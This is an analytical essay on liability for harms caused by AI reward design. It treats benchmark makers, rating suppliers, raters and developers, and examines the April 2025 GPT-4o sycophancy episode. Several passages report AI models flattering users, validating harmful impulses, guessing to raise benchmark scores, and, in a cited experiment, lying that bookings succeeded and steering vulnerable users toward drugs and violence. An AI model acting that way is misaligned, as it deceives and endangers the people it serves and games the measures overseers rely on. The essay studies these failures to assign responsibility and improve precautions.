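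Checking the program's accuracy would not have exposed this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) notes that the program predicted costs equally well for both groups. It worked by the standard used in its training, but the fault lay in the label, the quantity that the training data presents as the right answer.

The manufacturer, not the hospitals and insurers whose bills supplied the data, chose cost as the label. The health systems that bought the program accepted that choice and could have asked what the score measured. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* finds possible gaps in knowledge among the data scientists, compliance staff and doctors who used the scores. In the manufacturer's defense, predicting cost was standard in the industry, the data was plentiful, and cost was a reasonable thing to predict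 for a buyer that mainly wanted to save money. But unequal access to care was well known in American medicine, and someone choosing cost as a measure of need should have considered which patients had less spent on their care.

The response was mostly repair. The original study covered one program at one medical center, but the manufacturer, Optum, found the same bias in its own national data. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which cut the bias by 84%. New York regulators wrote to Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, asking it to either show that the program did not discriminate or stop using it. A 2024 federal rule required hospitals, insurers and others receiving federal health funds to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in the tools they use, although these users usually have no control over a tool's label.

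The episode also made it harder for later curators to claim they didn't know about the problem. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) includes a check on whether what a model predicts is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. The 2025 paper compared three possible labels (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) and could identify the least biased using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data. A company that made the same choice today would have to explain why it skipped a test that needs fairly little data.

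In the health app case, the developer chose the label by using approval as a proxy for a good answer. The supplier decided whose approval to measure, and about what. So the developer looks more like Optum than the supplier does, unless the supplier sold its ratings as a measure of answer quality, which would have encouraged the developer to make the same mistake.

### Benchmark makers

Some of the people who shape a model's rewards have never dealt with its developer. For example, university researchers often write benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, and release them for free. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that these tests help explain hallucination, a model's habit of stating falsehoods with confidence. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know", and the tenth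 gave only partial credit.

If a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model with any chance of being right should therefore guess.

Now subtract a penalty, L, for each wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is p can expect this score from answering:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × L

Declining still earns 0, so answering pays only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). To make it pay only above some chosen confidence t, the test should set L = t ÷ (1 − t). For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this example, apparently by mistake. The version that appeared in *Nature* in 2026 uses 3.)

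| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A benchmark that doesn't penalize wrong answers can rank one model above another that makes far fewer errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the *Nature* version) gives the example of SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it answered more than three-quarters of the questions wrongly. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

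Whether a benchmark's maker shares the blame when a model guesses and somebody gets hurt depends on how the benchmark influenced the model. A developer may use the benchmark directly as a training reward. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) discusses this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where an answer that produces no matching number earns no reward. In that case the benchmark grades the model during training, but the developer chose to use it that way. More often the influence is indirect. According to the *Nature* paper, developers in effect optimize for test scores throughout their work, including when they choose data and algorithms. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* is more cautious, saying that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations.

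Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which decides which scores to pursue and advertise. That doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it is a reason to be careful about any conclusion that moves blame from developers to the people who write tests. Test writers also cannot control how others use their scores. The creators of SimpleQA, which also came from OpenAI, did not intend accuracy to be the headline number, but it is often used that way.

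Benchmark makers can choose how to score errors, though. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes a benchmark that adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for an error and gives 0 for declining to answer. At its launch, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero, so the rest would have done at least as well by declining every question. The paper also finds that training with such a penalty can push a model toward declining everything if too many of its answers are wrong.

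Changing the test would not fix existing models either. When the *Nature* researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, four leading models declined to answer more often as the penalties rose, but all four still had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence changed little as penalties rose, but that they failed to act on it by declining to answer. A user harmed by a guess would therefore struggle to prove that a better benchmark would have prevented the harm.

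Another question is who should pick t, the confidence above which answering is worthwhile. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4 for wrong answers from systems that rely on a company's documents, which sets t at 80%. A sensible threshold for advice on stopping a blood thinner would be far higher. The writer of a general test cannot know every use, but a developer selling to health apps knows that its system will be used for health questions.

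Benchmark makers still have some responsibility to people they will never meet. They should say what their scores leave out, and once they know that developers train toward the test, they should fix any flaw that rewards dangerous behavior or at least publish a version without it. The makers of popular benchmarks have had a clear public explanation of this flaw since September 2025. Ignoring it would be a failing, though normally a much smaller one than the developer's.

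Courts might find that benchmark makers have a legal duty in extreme cases. In 1996 the New Jersey Supreme Court held the American Association of Blood Banks liable to a man who had contracted HIV from a transfusion. The association set the standards that blood banks followed and had cultivated that influence, though it had not supplied the blood. Other courts have refused to hold standard-setters liable when they had no power to enforce their standards. Academics who release a free test are more like those standard-setters. A company that sold developers a "medical safety score" and encouraged hospitals to rely on it would be more like the association.

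### When a supplier is liable

The ratings supplier is in a different position because it sold something that went into the product. Under the American Law Institute's version of the US product liability rule for component sellers, the seller is liable if a defect in the component caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product, and the integration made that product defective and caused the harm. A company that merely sells a sound part to someone who uses it badly is not liable.

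A company called Vitek used DuPont's Teflon in jaw implants, which broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont. Courts used similar reasoning to side with DuPont, because it had sold a general-purpose material and had not designed the implants.

Applied to the ratings, the rule turns on details that the investigators should look for in the contract and the emails:

- If the developer ordered a record of what people like, and the supplier delivered an honest one, the ratings were probably not defective. The developer used them for something they could not do.
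- If the contract required raters to judge other people's messages, and the supplier quietly had them write their own to save money, the ratings departed from their specification. The supplier is then exposed to the injured user, and to a contract claim from the developer as well.
- If the supplier's engineers helped to build the reward model and recommended the weight of 0.4, they took part in the integration, and honest ratings may not protect the supplier.

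All this assumes that data can be a product, and courts have ruled both ways on whether information is one. In 1991, a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the publisher of a mushroom guide whose readers had eaten poisonous mushrooms. The same court had earlier held a chart publisher, Jeppesen, strictly liable after a plane crash, even though its chart accurately reproduced a faulty government procedure. The court considered the charts technical tools and the book ideas and expression. Ratings that only a computer will read seem closer to the charts, but a court could decide otherwise.

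If data is not a product, the supplier could still be sued for negligence, and a court would weigh risks against precautions as it would for the developer. The supplier's knowledge of the ratings' purpose would matter a great deal, because it affects whether the supplier should have foreseen injuries to chatbot users.

A supplier of a whole model faces more risk than a supplier of ratings. Hilbert points to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who used a chatbot. Google had not deployed the chatbot, but the court kept Google in the case because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks. The ruling came before any trial, so it shows only what a plaintiff may try to prove. Hilbert admits proving each company's contribution is difficult under current law and suggests compensation funds as one remedy.

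### The raters

The people who rated the AI's outputs are at the bottom of the chain, and they risk becoming what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." According to an article on AIhub, the term means the position that absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A developer that blames "biased raters" is using them as a moral crumple zone.

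A rater might be told to mark how much they liked each answer, write a message about their own health, and give a high rating to the reply that agreed with them because they liked it. The rating would be accurate. Unlike Kerr's orphanage director, who knew what an orphanage was for, the rater might not know that the rating would train a chatbot, let alone one that patients would consult.

One rater also makes almost no difference to the result. If 500 raters produced 200 ratings each, each rater supplied 0.2% of the data, and the grader would almost certainly have scored agreement higher even if one rater had been left out. This is a weaker excuse than the rater's ignorance, because people can share blame for a harm that none of them could have prevented alone. For example, it would not excuse 500 raters who had all agreed to rate dishonestly.

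Raters can be at fault in more ordinary ways. Someone who clicks at random to finish sooner, or who hands the job to a chatbot after promising their own judgment, has cheated the supplier and may have made the grader worse. A rater with medical training who was hired to check for dangerous advice but approved it has failed at the task that protected patients. Following instructions would be a poor defense for a rater who understood that they would get people hurt, although someone who needs the work and can object only through a web form deserves some leniency.

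The rule that makes employers pay for their employees' carelessness usually does not cover independent contractors. Many raters are contractors, so a supplier may deny responsibility for a bad rating. But the supplier wrote the instructions, set the pay and the pace, and chose what to check. If hundreds of raters made the same apparent mistake, investigators should check whether the instructions led them to it.

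## Judging whether the grader's designers were careless

A rater who follows bad instructions usually has an excuse, but the grader's designers need a better one because they had more choice and more information. Whether they were careless depends on what a reasonable developer would have done with the information available at the time. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is unusually well documented because the company published two accounts of its own mistake, a short one within days and a longer one on May 2.

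### What happened with GPT-4o

OpenAI trains its chat models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, and it added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The invented case is similar, because any weight the developer gives to approval is taken from the old score.

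The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who try out each model by hand said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and had researchers working on related problems, but its launch review had no test for it. The company therefore had only the staff's vague unease to weigh against the good results, and it released the model.

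Those numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI's user trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and how people use the model. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will probably do well in a trial that measures them, whether or not its answers are good.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter account, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and mentions that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

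OpenAI said that launching was "the wrong call". That doesn't settle whether OpenAI was negligent, because careful people also make wrong decisions. It deserves credit for quickly reversing the launch, but the reversal came after the decision being judged.

### Who could claim a duty of care

A developer's duty of care mainly covers physical harm, and negligence law protects people against purely financial or emotional injury only in limited circumstances (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*). If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against anybody. Ramakrishnan wants courts to close this gap by requiring developers to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them.

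Most people upset or misled by the GPT-4o update would therefore have had no claim, however careless OpenAI had been. The user in the invented case had a stroke, which is a physical injury, so the duty is clear. Someone dividing blame rather than damages can ignore the distinction between physical injury and other harm, since persuading a person to quit their job can be careless even if it causes no physical injury.

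### What developers knew by April 2025

Researchers had been warning about human ratings for years. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user asked "Are you sure?"

To find out why, the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although people also favored truthful answers. The researchers then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on questions in which the user believed something false. It scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction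 with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

A defender of OpenAI could fairly reply that the evidence was mixed. Some forms of sycophancy increased while Claude 2 trained on its reward model, others didn't, and some were there from the start. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) found that another reward model, Starling, increased sycophancy only slightly, if at all. Shapira and colleagues say the evidence from this period was mostly observational and did not cleanly separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm.

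This defense would be stronger if OpenAI had used only paid raters. Users who press thumbs-up are judging answers to their own messages, and Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) specifically warned about training on such ratings five months before the update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small open model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement, and claiming that failed travel bookings had gone through. In another experiment, only 2% of the users rewarded bad advice. The model learned to recognize them from hints about their personality and gave them bad advice, while giving everyone else sensible answers.

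The users in these experiments were other AI models, so OpenAI could not have learned from the results how much real users would reward bad advice. But negligence law doesn't require anyone to foresee the exact size of a problem, or how it comes about. OpenAI's own discussions make it hard to deny that, by April 2025, a developer adding thumbs-up ratings to its reward should have expected a risk of more sycophancy, including toward people it could hurt.

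Bodily injury was only slightly harder to foresee. OpenAI wrote that using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had been less common a year earlier and had not been a primary focus. But its safety tests already included questions about suicide and health, so it knew people asked them. The developer in the invented case has even less of an excuse if it knew it was selling to a health app.

### What it could have done instead

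OpenAI could have taken several precautions in April 2025. It could have tested for sycophancy, using its own questions or those that Sharma and colleagues had already released. It could have given the thumbs ratings less weight, or used them only to find problems. It could also have held the update until somebody worked out what was bothering the testers.

Two other options involved changing the reward model. Sharma and colleagues made theirs less sycophantic by adding a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers. This takes almost no effort. *Linear Probe Penalties* adds a penalty for sycophancy to the reward, which reduced sycophancy even with Starling. Shapira and colleagues have since worked out a correction that stops training from increasing agreement while changing the model as little as possible. They published it in February 2026, after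 OpenAI's decision, so it can count only against developers who make the same mistake now.

Not every precaution would have worked. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training, the model did better on safety tests but behaved almost as badly as before. Having another AI filter out bad conversations helped more, but it sometimes led the model to manipulate people more subtly. A developer who tried one of these precautions, trusted the improved scores and released a harmful model might still have been careful.

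### Hand's test

How much care is enough? The best-known answer comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank in New York Harbor while nobody was aboard to look after it. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three quantities. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the size of the loss, then skipping the precaution is negligent when

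B < P × L

When the precaution reduces the risk without removing it, P is the reduction. B is the full burden of the precaution, including any benefit users lose.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars debate this definition of negligence. Jurors rarely hear the formula. California's standard instructions, for instance, ask them how a reasonably careful person would have acted. Many people also dislike putting a price on a stroke. But anyone who uses the formula has to name a particular precaution and say what it would have achieved, which helps even when the numbers are rough.

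Suppose that in the invented case, a careful developer tests its new grader on medical questions and leaves approval out of the score on those questions. A careful supplier has its raters judge other people's messages. A careful app company adds a warning and tells the chatbot to refer questions about medicines to a doctor. For every million users, these precautions cost the developer $1.5 million, the supplier $1 million and the app company $0.5 million. Each injury costs $1 million. The next table shows the number of injuries, excluding the few that would happen even if all three companies were careful.

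| Who is careless | Injuries per million users |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| Developer only | 2 |
| Supplier only | 0 |
| App company only | 1 |
| Developer and supplier | 6 |
| Developer and app company | 5 |
| Supplier and app company | 1 |
| All three | 10 |

Applying the test to one company means counting the injuries its care would prevent if the other two companies' conduct stayed the same. If all three are careless, there are 10 injuries. If the developer alone becomes careful, there is 1, so its care is worth $9 million.

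| Company | Cost of its care | Saving if the other two are careful | Saving if the other two are careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $1.5 million | $2 million | $9 million |
| Supplier | $1 million | $0 | $5 million |
| App company | $0.5 million | $1 million | $4 million |

The developer was careless whatever the others did, because its care always saves more than it costs. If only one of the others is careless, the developer's care saves $6 million or $4 million, depending on which one it is. The developer therefore can't excuse itself by pointing to the supplier's ratings or the app's missing warning. The same reasoning applies to the app company, whose care saves at least $1 million whatever the others do.

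The value of improving the supplier's ratings depends on how the developer uses them. If the developer leaves approval out of medical scores, the ratings don't affect medical answers, and spending $1 million to improve them prevents no injuries. If the developer uses approval heavily, better ratings save $4 million when the app company is careful and $5 million when it is careless. But the supplier had to decide how to collect the ratings before it could see how the developer would use them.

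Let q be the probability that the supplier should have assigned to heavy weighting. With a careful app company, better ratings are worth q × $4 million on average, which is more than $1 million if q is above 25%. With a careless app company, the threshold is 20%. A supplier that had reason to think the ratings were for a market research report would have a q well below either threshold and would not be careless. A supplier whose engineers recommended the weight of 0.4 would have a q near 100%. Most suppliers would be somewhere in between, and not knowing is a weak excuse for one that could have found out by sending an email.

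A developer with more users also has more reason to test its grader, because injuries rise with the number of users while the cost of testing hardly changes. If the developer's $1.5 million were a fixed cost and the other two companies were careful, the precaution would pay for itself at 750,000 users. With 500 million users, it would be worth taking even at a hundredth of the injury rate, since it would prevent 10 injuries. These rates are invented, but it is hard to think of realistic ones at which OpenAI could not have justified a sycophancy test.

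The case against giving the ratings any weight is less clear, because they were often useful and users liked the result. OpenAI was probably reasonable to add the thumbs ratings as an experiment, but careless to release the model without testing for the most predictable side effect.

### What other companies did

Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts treat a failure to follow an industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence. Following those customs helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee a win, because a whole industry can be careless. So developers could still be found negligent even if nobody else was testing for this.

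The classic example is a 1932 case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio to pick up the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court, in another opinion by Hand, held the owners liable because radios were cheap and obviously useful.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses the tugboat case against AI companies. The US standards agency NIST has a voluntary framework that calls for documenting safety tests and planning how to halt a system that proves unacceptably risky. Many leading developers do not appear to have such plans, and the paper concludes that they are probably already breaching a duty of care. That conclusion is premature, because a court might not adopt a voluntary framework as the standard, and a missing plan matters in a lawsuit only if it led to an injury. But the tugboat case does apply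 to a missing sycophancy test, because the test was also cheap and useful.

In April 2025, there was hardly any industry custom for designing graders. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, observes that lawyers have struggled to build negligence claims against software developers because it is hard to say what the standard of care is. However, OpenAI's own Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. A company's own rules don't define what the law requires, and it would be a pity if treating them that way discouraged companies from writing ambitious ones. But the Model Spec does show that OpenAI considered sycophancy a fault before it released a model without checking for it.

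After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. A developer who skips those steps today will find it harder to argue that no other developer takes them.

### Would more care have prevented the harm?

For GPT-4o, causation depends on whether a sycophancy test would have caught the problem. The change was so obvious that two days of ordinary use revealed it, so a decent test probably would have too. A test might still have missed it, since the manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained often scored no worse on standard sycophancy tests than before training. OpenAI could hardly argue that it would have launched anyway, because ignoring a failed test would also have been careless.

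An individual user would also need to show that the harmful conversation took place during the few days the faulty version was in use. Because the versions before and after it could be sycophantic too, the user would have to show that the earlier version would probably have answered differently.

In the invented case, the choice of precaution can decide the result. On the earlier figures, a user who got the agreeing answer would have had about a 92% chance of a careful one if the developer had left approval out of medical scores, and a 67% chance if it had halved approval's weight. But this user had already ignored a leaflet. Suppose there was a 60% chance that they would have listened to the chatbot. The chance that leaving approval out would have kept them on the pills is 0.92 × 0.6, or 55%, which just meets the "more likely than not" standard that American courts normally use. If the developer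 only had to halve the weight, the chance is 40%, and the user loses. The user's lawyer will therefore argue that the developer should have left approval out, and must show that this was worth the extra cost. The lawyer must also address the possibility that the user would have had the stroke even while taking the pills.

Developers sometimes argue that someone else's action broke the chain of causation. When a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would accept this defense only if the trick was sophisticated. The user here asked an ordinary question in ordinary words. The app company's failure to include a warning doesn't help the developer much either, since a developer who sells to many app companies should expect some to be careless.

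### Can a company's honesty be used against it?

OpenAI's longer account would be very useful to anyone suing over the update because it describes the missing test, the testers' doubts and the decision to launch anyway. Two rules that might seem to keep the account out of court are narrower than a reader might expect.

Federal Rule of Evidence 407, which the judge quotes in *Rigsbee v. City County of Honolulu* (2019), applies to measures that would have made an earlier injury less likely. A plaintiff can't use these measures to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning, but can use them for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code is a similar rule for negligence. According to Advocate Magazine's *Subsequent remedial measures*, the California drafters feared that people would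 put off repairs if a jury could treat a repair as an admission of fault.

These rules protect the repair itself but generally not an investigation into what went wrong. In *Rigsbee*, the fire department wrote a report after a Honolulu firefighter died. The plaintiff agreed to leave out the report's recommendations but wanted to use its fact-finding and analysis, and the judge denied the city's motion to exclude evidence. In *Ponds et al v. Force Corporation*, another federal court held that Rule 407 did not bar most of a "Root Cause Investigation Report". A court would probably treat OpenAI's explanation of its mistake the same way, and the usual rule against secondhand statements would not help OpenAI, because that rule generally allows a party's own words to be used against it.

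California makes an exception that matters to the many AI companies based there. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the Supreme Court of California held that section 1151 does not apply when the claim is strict liability for a defective product. As *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases*, part of an evidence treatise, explains, the court thought that a large manufacturer would make the repair anyway to protect its image and avoid more lawsuits. The federal rule has covered such claims since an amendment in 1997. The results for GPT-4o would look roughly like this:

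| Evidence | Negligence claim | Strict product claim, California state court | Strict product claim, federal court |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rollback and the new sycophancy tests | Not usable to prove fault | Usable | Not usable to prove a defect |
| The published explanation of what went wrong | Probably usable | Probably usable | Probably usable |

The law thus gives more protection to a company that quietly fixes a grader than to one that also explains the mistake. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that fear of liability will discourage AI companies from investigating or recording risks. Ramakrishnan shares the concern and thinks the problem may be worse in AI than in other industries, where regulators often require testing and disclosure. A company can also have its lawyers run the investigation, which often keeps the analysis secret.

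Lawmakers could respond by requiring companies to investigate and document risks and letting them use that work as evidence of care, as van der Merwe and colleagues suggest. Ramakrishnan proposes letting a jury infer carelessness from the behavior alone when a model does something clearly wrong, such as encouraging a user to kill themselves. Plaintiffs would then depend less on confessions. Under a stronger version, the developer would have to prove it had been careful, which would give it a reason to keep good records.

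A candid developer will look worse than a silent one because it has supplied the evidence against itself. Anyone dividing blame outside a courtroom can correct for this directly. If the silent developer has no record of a sycophancy test either, an investigator shouldn't assume that it ran one.

### Was it reasonable to train the model at all?

The discussion so far has taken the decision to build the model for granted and considered how carefully the developer trained it. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), argues that negligence law is limited to that question. If someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a company used the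 standard safety techniques but not whether it should have built a system that nobody fully understands. Those techniques may not be good enough, since nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe.

Weil's solution is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. People who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger must pay for the harm that results from the danger, even if they took every reasonable precaution. If AI developers were liable in the same way, they would have a reason to weigh the whole project and to look for precautions that no court would think of. They might also hold a model back until safety research caught up. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a narrower bill that Weil helped design for Rhode Island. It would make the developer pay when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it, unless the user or a company that modified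 the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

Ramakrishnan replies that Weil is wrong about negligence. In 2014, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take. In an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, a judge wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan also doubts that a jury would sympathize with a developer who said that nobody could have predicted what its model would do. Developers facing lawsuits, including several over GPT-4o, do not seem to have tried that argument, and say instead that they took reasonable precautions.

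The two also disagree about incentives. Weil thinks that if AI's benefits exceed its harms, developers and their customers can afford to pay for the harms. Ramakrishnan answers that many of the benefits go to people who never pay the developer, so a company that has to pay for all the harm may withhold models that are good for society overall.

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence can deter better than strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt the company. Suppose a company worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the other, which is more profitable, has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would ruin the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a jury might decide that the company was careful because it chose the safer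 release, and this would save it. Weil recognizes the bankruptcy problem and proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a company was risking a much larger one, but this only works if such accidents are much more common than the disasters.

Other critics object to treating all AI alike. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, notes that an AI treadmill and an AI demolition robot pose very different risks. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would make companies pay without proof of fault in some areas, depending on what risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Physical injuries might qualify, but losses from AI financial advice would not, because a market crash hits everyone at once and nobody can insure against it. A health chatbot seems a good candidate for this kind of liability, although training with one bad grader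 could lead it to injure many users in the same week.

For now, courts are unlikely to adopt Weil's view. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that judges deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Judges rarely add new activities to this category. A chatbot would fit it poorly if ordinary precautions costing only $3 million could prevent 10 injuries per million users.

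Weil's objection also has less force against a grader than against a whole model. Adding approval to the score was a separate decision from building a chatbot, and leaving it out was a precaution that Hand's test can assess. Strict liability would make more difference to users who get hurt despite everyone's care. Even without approval in the score, the chatbot agrees 3 times in 100, and a user hurt by one of those answers would lose a negligence claim. Under strict liability the user would receive compensation, but the developer would be no more to blame.

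## Judging whether the reward made the product defective

In a product liability case, a jury judges the chatbot rather than the people who made it. Suppose the developer in the invented case tested for sycophancy but the test missed the problem, as standard tests often missed the manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained. A jury might well find that the developer took reasonable care. It could still find the chatbot defective, because a chatbot that agrees with 36 in 100 patients who wrongly want to stop their pills is just as dangerous even if its makers were careful.

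Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, thinks this focus on design rather than conduct suits AI, because outsiders often can't see how developers work. But the shift away from conduct is only partial. American courts first developed strict liability mainly for manufacturing defects, such as a hairline crack that makes a Coca-Cola bottle explode. They reasoned that the manufacturer could test for such faults, while an injured person would struggle to prove what went wrong at the factory. These reasons seemed weaker when people sued over products built exactly to plan. Courts then began weighing a design's risks against its benefits, which is close to how they judge negligence.

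### Two tests for a bad design

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Sharkey reports that most courts now use some form of risk-utility for design claims. Courts have not widely adopted the American Law Institute's stricter version, which requires the plaintiff to point to a reasonable alternative design.

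California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending, lets a plaintiff use either test, and its version of the second test is unusually favorable to plaintiffs. In a 1978 case about a construction loader, the state's supreme court held that once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible when the company made the product, and what the safer design's cost and disadvantages would have been.

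Most people would expect a health app not to praise a heart patient for stopping a blood thinner. In a federal suit against OpenAI, the estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself similarly argues that no reasonable consumer would expect a chatbot to validate a user's paranoid delusions (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

OpenAI could reply that this is the wrong test. In 1994 the same California court limited the consumer expectations test to dangers people can judge from everyday experience. Everyone knows that a car shouldn't explode at a traffic light, but few people have a settled idea of how safely a chatbot should handle a delusion. The test would also protect consumers less as they learned about sycophancy, since they expect the dangers they know about. A company whose chatbots had flattered people for years might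 then have a better defense than a newcomer.

Evidence about the reward matters much more under the risk-utility test than under the consumer expectations test. Jurors applying consumer expectations compare the answer with what a user would expect, so it makes little difference whether the grader rewarded that answer or the model carried it over from something else. Under risk-utility, the grader is usually central because the obvious alternative to a chatbot that learned bad advice from its grader is the same chatbot trained with a different grader.

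### What a safer grader would look like

A developer can change the weight on a reward signal, replace the signal, or add a penalty. The plaintiff has to show that such a change would have made the chatbot safer while keeping it useful, so measuring bad advice isn't enough. A chatbot that disagreed with everyone would never endorse a dangerous idea, but nobody would want to use it.

Suppose that the experts in the invented case add a second set of medical messages in which the user is right, for instance that a cold will pass without antibiotics. Here the agreeing answer gets 0.7 on the old score and a disagreeing one gets 0.5. Predicted approval is still 0.9 for agreeing and 0.4 for disagreeing, and the starting model agrees 80 times in 100. With better ratings, approval is 0.6 and 0.5, as before. The formula for the optimal response, with β at 10, gives these results:

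| Grader for medical questions | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| As released, with approval at 0.4 | 36 in 100 | 99 in 100 |
| Approval at 0.2 | 12 in 100 | 98 in 100 |
| Approval left out | 3 in 100 | 97 in 100 |
| Approval at 0.4, from ratings of other people's messages | 10 in 100 | 95 in 100 |
| As released, minus 0.3 for any agreeing answer | 3 in 100 | 83 in 100 |

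Leaving approval out of the reward removes nearly all the bad advice and loses two good answers in 100. The blanket penalty on agreement prevents just as much bad advice, but the chatbot disputes 17 in 100 messages from users who are right, perhaps including some who think their chest pain needs an ambulance. A developer could fairly reject that design. A penalty only for agreeing with mistaken users would be better, but the plaintiff would have to show that somebody could have built a reliable detector of such users at the time.

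The developer may also argue that people enjoy agreement and that this enjoyment is a benefit of the design. That is fair for jokes and holiday plans, where approval could keep its full weight in the reward, but it is a poor reason to count approval on medical questions.

To prove figures like these, the plaintiff's experts would repeat the retraining test with each alternative grader. They should measure usefulness with the developer's own tests, because the developer can hardly dismiss those as unfair.

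All this requires evidence that only the developer has. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) expects the main fight in the ChatGPT cases to be over discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. It predicts that plaintiffs will ask for safety evaluations, records of attempts to break the model, and messages about product plans. Those documents may show what the company knew, but a plaintiff who wants to prove an alternative design also needs the grader, its weights and the checkpoints.

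It is easier to prove that a safer design was possible when a safer version already exists. If the developer was selling a less sycophantic model the week before, as OpenAI was before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it can hardly claim that such a model was impossible. Published experiments also help, though they involve other models. In Meta's experiment with hearts, the lighter weight kept about a third of the increase in hearts with a quarter of the loss in helpfulness.

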